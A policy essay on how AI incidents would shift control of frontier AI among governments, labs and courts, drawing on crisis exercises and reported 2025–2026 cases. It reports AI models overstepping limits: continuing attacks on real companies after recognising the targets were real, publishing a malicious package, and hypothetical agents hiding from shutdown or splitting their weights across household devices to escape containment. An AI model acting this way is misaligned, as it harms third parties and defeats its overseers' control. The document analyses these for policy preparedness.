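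In the first scenario, governments build the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict AI development, and later use them to stop frontier work until it is safe to resume. In the US National Project, which draws partly on Aschenbrenner, Washington races ahead and tries to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the situation in 2025, when the agenda appeared. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to attack each other's AI projects, so a foreign rival has some power to stop an American lab.

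If these ratings are right, a government that feared only misuse could choose any scenario except Light-Touch, while one that feared losing control of AI would have only one good option, the halt. But the ratings are broad judgments from a team that openly favours a halt.

The team argues that Light-Touch won't last because governments will step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. It gives less support to the claim that a halt can work. The agenda leaves roughly 400 research questions open, including how to monitor chips, win the cooperation of other states and enforce a long moratorium, and how AI projects and governments should respond to an emergency. The team therefore treats an incident as something to prepare for and does not say which of the four scenarios one would bring about.

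RAND, an American policy research organisation, has written eight scenarios about AGI and world politics. In one, "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

### RAND's crisis games

RAND has also run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In its "Day After" exercises, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours to work through a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually need no preparation. In the best-documented version, they play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the situation changes halfway through, usually for the worse.

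*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

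The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and move forces to deter it from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A military response to China would rule out cooperating with it, so the players put a high value on finding the culprit quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

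The results contain much less about who should control the labs. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five plans that emerged from the discussions, but none is about who should run AI companies. Some of the players' requests would make the companies more important to the government. Many players noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, so analysing a rogue model might require a partnership with the labs. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to continue AI research during an attack in order to build better defences.

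The design partly explains this result. The organisers asked the players how to respond to the attack, gave them prepared options and ended the game after two hours. A real crisis would last for months, with hearings, lawsuits and elections. All the players had executive branch roles. Nobody played a member of Congress, a judge, a state governor or a chief executive, so control could hardly have passed to any of them.

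Two other RAND exercises had different triggers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving labs access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

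The game started with a rival's programme and a company's success, and the discussion was largely about how to help American developers. In Robot Insurgency, which started with an attack, participants discussed finding the culprit and shutting systems down. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used a third trigger, the accidental release of a virus made with AI, which causes a global pandemic. Its ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, examined how the government should respond. The scenario involves both deliberate misuse and an accident, and investigators of a real incident could face the same mixture.

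Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the pandemic exercises, describes the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", a fair description of what such games can do. Four groups reached different conclusions about the same attack when they suspected different culprits, which is good evidence that attribution matters to the response. The exercises provide little evidence of how often officials would suspect China, or whether they would keep to the same view with real lives at stake. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, also held a full-day scenario exercise, the basis for CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

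The Washington Examiner op-ed *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) draws on the IAPS forecasting workshop, not a separate exercise. Its writer, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, concludes that the workshop "confirmed that a Manhattan Project 2.0 was not feasible". *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* shows that the participants were less certain, giving a government-led project about one chance in three.

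Laye's own proposal copies the partnership between government and industry that produced COVID-19 vaccines. Officials would set goals, coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and manage public announcements, while companies continued much of the research. His reasons are competition with China and the labs' weak defences against espionage. He is certain that this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but offers no argument for that timeline.

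### The AI companies' own planning

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what might happen after a catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack could come from AI agents that escape a company's internal tests or from someone who finds a new way to misuse an available model. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises but doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

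The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after an incident. They see three obstacles. Congress may lack the necessary expertise, a sudden stop to AI investment could damage an already fragile economy, and open-weight models capable of harm are already in circulation. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals think the only solution to the open-weight problem is to use AI against rogue AI. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game made a similar point. This matters for the question of control because an AI attack might make the government more dependent on the labs just as the public turns against them.

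The planners were right that Democrats would win in November. Their other assumptions deserve more caution because the companies have a stake in them. Executives who expect Congress to struggle also spend much of their effort educating its members, hoping to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. One Democratic aide was more optimistic about Congress, citing the parties' cooperation during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

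### Triggers and final holders

The table compares the scenarios and exercises by their trigger and by who ends up controlling frontier AI, or the specific AI system involved.

| Scenario or exercise | Trigger | Who ends with control |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's essay | Superintelligence becomes vital to national security | The US government, through one project |
| Soft nationalization, 2029 case | China's advance in AI weapons | The labs, tied more closely to the defence industry |
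| Soft nationalization, 2035 case | A startup's AI can design targeted viruses | The US government, which buys the startup |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, February 2027 | Chinese theft of a model | OpenBrain, with military and intelligence staff inside |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Leaked evidence of misalignment | A joint committee on paper, and increasingly the AI itself |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, halt | Political will, with no specified incident | States acting together |
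| RAND, The Corked Bottle | A large-scale AI malfunction | No single holder, because the world halts development |
| Predd and colleagues, Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American success | Undecided, though players often favoured more help for companies |
| Smith and colleagues, Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack by rogue AI agents | Undecided, though many players expected to need the labs |
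| Companies' planning, reported by Curi | A cyberattack on essential services | The companies, if Congress cannot act |

Writers tend to give control to different parties depending on whether the crisis is a foreign threat or a developer failure. When the threat comes from China, the American government gains power over the labs and works with them to stay ahead. When the AI itself fails, writers are more likely to put a committee in charge or have several countries stop the work. The 2035 startup scenario is an exception, because a danger found at home leads to full government ownership.

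The pattern is weak evidence about the real world because the writers read one another and MIRI's team clearly prefers a halt. The most useful comparison is within the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, where the same president and company face both kinds of incident. The government sends in security staff after the theft, and after the leak it takes seats on a committee that can stop a model. But eight months pass between the two events and the AI becomes far more capable in that time, which could explain the stronger response.

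None of the ten rows ends with more power for American courts, state governments or outside auditors. This probably reflects how such scenarios are written more than how likely those outcomes are. Most of the writers and organisers are interested in national security or superintelligence, and a story about a president and one company is easier to tell than one about fifty state attorneys general. Slow institutions can still gain some control after the emergency, but most of these scenarios end before then.

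## Misuse attacks compared with misalignment accidents

Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a quick way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on somebody's orders. The two kinds of harm leave officials with different problems. After a misuse attack, officials face an enemy who meant to do damage and may try again. They will want to find the attackers, cut off their access to the model and protect its weights from theft. Police, intelligence agencies and armed forces already do this sort of work.

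After a misalignment accident, there is no attacker to pursue. Either the developer was careless, or even a careful developer could not have made the system reliable, and the same thing could happen with the next model. Regulators can inspect the company and delay its next release, and courts can make it pay for the damage. Officials could also take the model into government custody, though it is much less clear which body would do so.

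This suggests that attacks strengthen security agencies, while accidents strengthen regulators. If this held generally, the cause of an incident would be a good predictor of who ends up in control.

### One outage with two possible causes

Suppose card payments and cash machines fail across ten American states for three days. In one version, a criminal group abroad caused the outage with help from a model that anyone can rent online. In the other, a frontier lab was testing how well its own agents could hack when they escaped the test and broke into the payment network. The damage and the victims are the same, so any difference in the aftermath comes from the cause.

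The first day looks much the same whether the cause is misuse or misalignment. The banks call the FBI, which investigates break-ins, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps victims restore their systems. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve try to keep money moving, and the NSA looks for signs of a foreign government. Hugging Face also went to law enforcement after its July 2026 break-in, although no human had directed the attack, according to the think tank commentary *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (CNAS, 2026). Security and law enforcement agencies therefore get a head start even when the cause turns out to be an accident. They might also press for drastic steps, since RAND's players leaned towards more aggressive measures when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming.

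The responses to the two versions start to differ in the first month, once investigators know the cause. After the attack, the developer closes the criminals' accounts and hands over its records. Prosecutors bring charges, and military hackers may go after the group's servers abroad. The White House presses every lab to check who its customers are. After the accident, investigators trace the cause to the lab itself. The lab stops its tests and searches for copies of the agents, and officials have to decide whether to believe what it tells them. CAISI can send testers if the company agrees. Banks sue, state attorneys general open inquiries and a congressional committee summons the chief executive. But the lab needs no permit to start training again, so pressure from the president may be the fastest way to keep it from doing so.

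By the end of the first year, the attack has probably led to lasting rules on customer checks and the protection of model weights, with security agencies advising on both. The outcome of the accident is less certain. Congress may have created an inspector with legal powers, and courts will still be deciding who pays. If Congress has failed to agree, the measures the White House improvised in the first month are likely to remain in place.

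The two causes also put pressure on different decisions:

| Decision | After the attack | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Little change | Officials want checks before large training runs |
| Release | Delays for models that are good at hacking | Safety clearance for any frontier model |
| Stop | The lab closes some accounts and keeps the service running | Officials want the power to halt a test or a model inside the lab |
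| Use | Customer checks, with priority for approved defenders | Limits on how the lab uses its own agents |

Most of the changes after the attack concern the lab's customers, while the accident gives officials a reason to intervene in the lab's own research. Accidents may therefore threaten the companies' control more than attacks that do just as much harm.

### Where the rule breaks down

The proposals that followed the July break-in partly support the rule. CNAS recommended several civilian measures, including mandatory incident reporting, which Representative Nathaniel Moran had proposed in a June bill. It also called for more funding for CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Independent estimates of what CAISI needs range from $59 million to $100 million.

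CNAS also wants to extend the framework in Trump's June order to powerful models that companies use only internally. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, so this remedy for an accident could let the NSA see more of what the labs are doing.

An accident could also lead officials to take custody of a model. Inspection makes sense only if the company can run the model safely once it knows what to fix. CNAS notes that OpenAI apparently did not know its models had reached Hugging Face's systems until about a week later. After a much worse accident, officials might conclude that no company should hold such a model. They would then look for a guarded site with a lot of computing power. The military and the national laboratories have such sites, but a small testing office does not.

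*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast or too closely for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against human control. Both count as misalignment accidents here because no person intended the harm. For the accidental kind, the paper recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For the adversarial kind, it recommends increasingly severe steps. Senior officials would authorise each step under national security procedures and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

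In the payments example, the response would depend on whether the agents had entered the network by mistake or were hiding from the engineers trying to shut them down. If they were hiding, custody could last a long time, because it is hard to prove that no copy survives. Gruetzemacher describes how a contained system might have split its weights across many household devices so that it could reassemble itself when the restrictions end.

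The main argument against government custody is that, with so much AI talent in private companies, a government that seized a model would still need the lab's engineers to study it. It could freeze the model without them, so one accident seems more likely to give officials the power to stop a particular system than to put them in charge of a lab.

The rule can also fail after an attack, because an attack may strengthen the labs. The FBI can pursue a criminal group, but thousands of banks and power companies would have to defend themselves, probably with the labs' AI. A lab that supplies these tools has a strong argument against any order to shut it down, and it may help decide which defenders get access first. But a lab that depends on government contracts may have to accept the government's choice of customers.

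Some incidents involve both an attacker and a careless developer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how ready the US government was for three scenarios: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The theft is an attack, but weak security at the lab may have made it possible. Wasil and colleagues recommended placing auditors inside companies whose models affect national security, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Such auditors could help in all three scenarios, so a regulatory remedy may follow an attack as well as an accident.

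The rule predicts who investigates in the first month better than it predicts who holds control a year later. It is weakest for accidents, because it depends on a regulator with powers that no US regulator has.

### Severity, victims and open models

Three other features of an incident affect the response, and each can vary whatever the cause.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the type of incident alone is a weak guide to what a government would need to be able to do. The paper groups 28 scenarios into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, the scenarios vary in features such as whether anyone intended the outcome and how many people had access to the AI. The team rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario,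 and the ratings differed about as much within classes as between them. These ratings are preliminary, because the team did them itself, covered only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and gave each one at most two ratings.

The more severe an incident is, the higher the level at which decisions about it tend to be made. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. In the mildest, the developer can contain the problem without disrupting more than one data centre. In the next, authorities shut down parts of the network or groups of data centres. In the most severe, they cut off power and other essential infrastructure, which would probably harm billions of people and would need approval at the highest political level. The president would make that decision whether a terrorist or a software fault had started the incident.

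Preparing for the worst cases could itself transfer control to governments. Mengesha and colleagues found that the only extra capabilities needed for existential scenarios, compared with other global catastrophes, were ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that built all of these would hold much of the power to stop frontier AI before any incident happened.

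Whether an incident has visible victims is separate from how hard it is to contain. The payments outage would affect millions of people, but it would be easy to contain if the lab could switch off its agents. A lab might also discover that a model had copied itself to outside computers without harming anyone. Specialists would find that much more alarming, but nobody else would see it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, said after the July break-in that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while those inside a lab's own systems can stay hidden. Victims who have lost money can also sue, which gives courts a role. If nobody outside the lab is harmed, the matter is more likely to stay between the company and a few officials.

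A government that takes control of a closed model's developer also controls the model, because the developer can close accounts, search its records and change the system for every user at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. If the criminals in the payments example had used one, taking over its developer would not stop them. Officials would have to turn to cloud providers, the banks' defences and limits on future open releases, and closed labs might well support those limits.

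An accident with an open model also shifts attention away from the developer. The company running the agents might be a bank or a small software firm, and its failure would be a poor reason to take over a frontier lab. Open models therefore weaken the case for seizing a lab after either kind of incident, but strengthen the case for restricting their release.

### Gaps in planning for loss of control

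Governments have had much more practice with cyberattacks than with AI systems that escape human control. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses at every stage of the response to such incidents.

Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. Models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and outsiders can modify open models with little oversight. After an accident, the government's main source of evidence is therefore the company it is investigating. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider compulsory reporting and set up protected channels for whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues had earlier described a loss-of-control scenario in which worried employees did not know whom to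 contact.

There is also no agreed point at which an incident becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks handle escalation differently and that no clear threshold exists for an emergency response. Researchers have proposed several scales. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses severity and persistence to distinguish "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sets out warning levels up to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. The middle levels depend on how often worrying behaviour appears in systems already in use, which suits a problem that builds up slowly. Measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4, so a sudden escape from a test could reach that level with no earlier warning. A scale like this would affect who holds control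 only if the government also named the official who must act at each level.

According to Somani and colleagues, firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran two exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a frontier lab. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what current models could do.

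The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests why these gaps are hard to close one at a time. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were indispensable, so a government missing any one of them would fail. If each had a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time (0.9¹²), compared with 73% for a scenario that needed just three. The team also judged that existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis but could help much less in a loss of control. Agencies with established duties can take up much of the work after an attack, but an accident leaves more to improvise, and the president is best placed to do that quickly.

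Some proposals would settle in advance who leads the response to an incident. In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, updating CISA's response plans with help from AI companies, and preparing policies for particular scenarios. They feared that a disaster could otherwise produce a public backlash like the one that held back nuclear power. Mengesha and colleagues similarly urge governments to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis, which they think would take few resources. An early choice could matter a great deal, because the chosen body would start with staff, contacts and information that its rivals lacked.

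### What the public wants after each kind of incident

Public opinion could influence Congress in the months after an incident, but surveys provide little evidence of how the cause would change it. In August 2026 YouGov asked people in Britain about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Most respondents (56%) thought the company that built and deployed the system was most responsible, while 14% blamed individual researchers or engineers and 8% blamed the government. Respondents preferred remedies through courts and regulators. 64% supported making companies legally liable and 61% supported stricter government rules on testing, compared with 42% for independent audits before deployment and 24% for self-regulation.

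The best evidence on misuse comes from the American survey experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). In one, 38% of respondents who had read about deceptive uses of AI in elections supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. Those who had read about deception were also more willing to put safety ahead of innovation. Another experiment also found that reading about deception increased support for a halt. In its control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported one.

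These results don't show that misuse makes people want a ban while accidents make them want regulation, because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and deceptive campaigning is a much milder harm than a payments failure. A direct test would randomly assign people to read versions of an outage story that differ only in the cause, then ask them who should decide whether the model stays in use. About 430 people in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference like the one in the election experiment.

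Many American voters already wanted more government involvement in AI before the July break-in. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. A misuse attack or a misalignment accident may therefore do more to make voters care about AI regulation than to change their minds about it. The poll did not specify which part of government should review the models, so a president who gave the job to the NSA and a Congress that gave it to CAISI could both claim public support. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar states from regulating it.

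## Who is blamed, and which institution that empowers

Before an incident can change who controls a model, somebody has to establish whether it was an attack or an accident. That can take three separate findings, which different people make at very different speeds.

Technical attribution establishes which system did the damage, on whose account, and whether a person told it to. The lab usually works this out first because it holds the records of what its model did. Victims have their own server logs, and outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, can check the lab's findings if the lab lets them. When the evidence points to people, the FBI looks for suspects to charge, and the NSA looks for foreign intelligence services behind them.

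Legal attribution determines who is guilty or who has to pay. Prosecutors, state attorneys general and victims bring the cases, and judges and juries decide them, sometimes years later. Political attribution is a public claim about who is at fault. A president, committee chair or company spokesperson can make one within hours, without proof.

The three findings may differ on who is to blame. In the payments outage, engineers might trace the break-in to a lab's agents, while a court makes a software supplier pay for a flaw it had ignored. The president might have blamed Beijing on the first evening. The president's version is most likely to determine who takes control, because officials write emergency orders long before a court rules.

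Politics can also influence the legal finding of blame. On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to target foreign states, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies that break the law. According to the National Law Review, the department's lawyers should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. The notice gives the task force no formal veto, but its senior officials could learn of a case against a lab early enough to slow it down.

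### Five findings and who gains from them

Blame on a foreign state tends to strengthen the intelligence agencies and the president. Much of the evidence is in foreign networks that only the agencies can lawfully enter, and sanctions, export controls and cyber operations are mainly tools of the executive branch. The 2026 dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, followed this pattern. Just Security recounts that in February OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek were harvesting its models' answers, and Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its model Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, about seven months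 after the companies' accusations, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Because the American labs were the victims, nobody had a reason to take anything away from them.

The president can also decline to act on such a finding, perhaps because the government wants a trade deal. The advisory came shortly before planned talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and Beijing called the claims groundless, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

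When the culprit is a criminal group, the FBI and federal prosecutors gain most, since they already have the powers they need. An attack by a terrorist group would also involve the intelligence agencies. But arrests are slow, and suspects abroad may never face trial, so the lab may do more than the police to end the attack. It can close the attackers' accounts the same day, and each time it does, it strengthens the argument that it should decide who may use the model.

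Blame on a named lab favours courts, state attorneys general and Congress, as in the accident version of the payments outage. But a lab that is blamed does not always lose control. In the test breaches of 2026, three labs admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they did not lose any of the four decisions because of the admissions alone.

When anyone can download a model, officials have no accounts to close, so they turn to whoever they can reach. In April 2026 two House committee chairmen opened an investigation of Chinese models, many of them open-weight. They wrote first to two American companies, Airbnb and Anysphere, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Airbnb uses an Alibaba model for customer service, and Anysphere's coding model was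 reportedly built on one from Moonshot AI. Several months earlier, the chairmen had urged the Department of War to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, which would restrict its contracts with them. Blaming Chinese models strengthens the officials who control trade and government purchasing, and it helps closed American labs sell their products. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has given a reason for doing less. According to Axios, he argues that models built by distillation may not keep up as American labs get better at detecting it.

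If nobody knows the cause of an incident, power goes to those who can act without naming a culprit. A court needs a defendant, but a president can order networks shut down and a lab can switch off its model. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more of these temporary measures accumulate. Aviation, unlike AI, has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It starts work after a crash before anyone knows the cause, so an unexplained accident adds to its authority.

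### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities. On November 13 it made the case public in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

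Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its published account did not include the evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, described some of it in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

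Working hours are weak evidence, since anyone who wants to look Chinese can work Chinese hours. The overlap with earlier operations is much stronger evidence, but outsiders could not check it. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker, but Anthropic shared these only with partners. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a Chinese one, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

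Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was small, but it shows how much depended on the company, because only someone with the logs could have known which figure was right.

Congress largely accepted the company's version. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and its letter took nearly all its facts about the campaign from Anthropic's account. At the hearing on December 17, Logan Graham of Anthropic testified under oath that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. He asked for a law to secure and expand CAISI's testing, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and a continued American lead in computing power. The transcript, the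 House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), also shows Representative Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, using the case to attack Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, said the hearing was "not about slowing innovation", and according to Axios he raised the possibility of a working group.

The Chinese state was blamed, and Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed, became the main expert witness. The NSA gained no visible new power from the hearing. If any institution came out stronger, it was Anthropic, followed by the committee.

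### The breaches during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, runs simulated networks in which AI models try to hack fictional targets. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic decided to search its own past tests. It began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

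The models were supposed to have no internet access, and were told in their instructions that they had none, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third, newer model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

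The models got out because the connection was open, and some of them carried on because of their own choices. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Meta, which had a similar breach, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also links Irregular's test environments to an OpenAI incident, separate from the one at Hugging Face. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's reply that there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed environment.

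Which of these causes is blamed affects who controls frontier AI. If a contractor made a mistake, the labs can respond by checking contractors more carefully themselves. If the model was at fault, outsiders have a reason to want the power to stop it.

The labs and Irregular held nearly all the evidence. Irregular would not tell The Record whether the flaw had affected other clients, and legal liability was still unresolved in August. METR stood to gain the most, because Anthropic was negotiating an outside review that would give METR every transcript. But METR would get that access by agreement with the company it was reviewing.

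### The party with the most to lose

In both cases, the first account of what happened came from a company that could lose customers, lawsuits or its freedom to operate as a result. Such an account may be true, but it deserves less weight when it favours the company. Suppose, for illustration, that contractors' mistakes cause half of all test breaches and the model's own behaviour causes the other half. Suppose also that a lab always reports a contractor's mistake honestly, but blames the contractor for half the breaches its model caused. It would then blame the contractor in 75% of breaches and be right in two-thirds of those (0.5 / 0.75). Hearing the lab blame a contractor should therefore raise an outsider's confidence that the contractor was at fault only from 50% to 67%. An outsider could fully believe the lab when it blamed its own model, because in this example it never does so falsely.

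By this reasoning, the most credible parts of Anthropic's two disclosures are the embarrassing ones. The company had no obvious reason to invent the attack through Claude or Opus 4.7's failure to stop. Blaming China and emphasizing a misconfiguration were more convenient for it, and outsiders were less able to check those claims.

Outside sources sometimes help to check a lab's account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) links another group of hackers to Russian state espionage and notes that this finding agrees with public reporting. That agreement is useful if the other investigators had evidence of their own. Governments can also produce their own logs. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own test network, according to ComplexDiscovery, so it could publish the finding without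 relying on either lab's account.

A victim abroad is in an even weaker position. An OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A portal's records can show which files someone opened and when, but OpenAI holds the agent's instructions and record of reasoning, which show why. Australian authorities can investigate a breach of their systems and might restrict the company's business in Australia, but they have no direct say over how it trains or tests models in the United States. Blame for such an incident could strengthen Australian regulators without changing who controls the model. It would affect American decisions only if Washington took up the complaint.

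### When an accident looks like a foreign attack

Someone who discovered Mythos 5's package on their network in spring or summer 2026 would have found stolen passwords and malware from a newly created account. These would have looked like the work of criminals or spies, and nothing the victim could see would have pointed to a test at an AI lab.

Suppose officials blame China for a much more damaging break-in of this kind. The NSA and the military take the lead and classify the evidence, so courts and outside researchers can't check it. Officials treat the lab as a potential victim or a useful partner, and nobody inspects it, even though its agents may still be running. China denies responsibility, but few believe it because a guilty government would deny it too. Retaliation then rules out the cooperation with China that RAND's players wanted against a rogue AI.

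A correction weeks later would not undo all this. To withdraw the emergency measures, the officials who accused China would have to admit their mistake. If the lab had known the truth and kept quiet, it could suffer badly, and Congress and the courts would have a much stronger case for intervening. Officials could also mistake an attack for an accident, and might then spend weeks inspecting a lab while the attackers remained in the network.

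Before they blame a foreign state, officials could ask every frontier lab to search its records for evidence that its agents had been online. Just asking the labs whether this had happened would not have been enough in the spring, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines had internet access. Anthropic's staff found the incidents within a day once they searched the records of 141,006 test runs.

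### Reporting rules and an independent investigator

Under a legal duty to report, labs would no longer decide when to disclose incidents. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a detailed version based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument, including a near miss, would count as an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their security.

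This would move much of the technical finding from the lab to the agency. But the company would still write the claims, and vague claims would produce few reportable incidents. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so breaches during internal tests, like those at Irregular, could fall outside it. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

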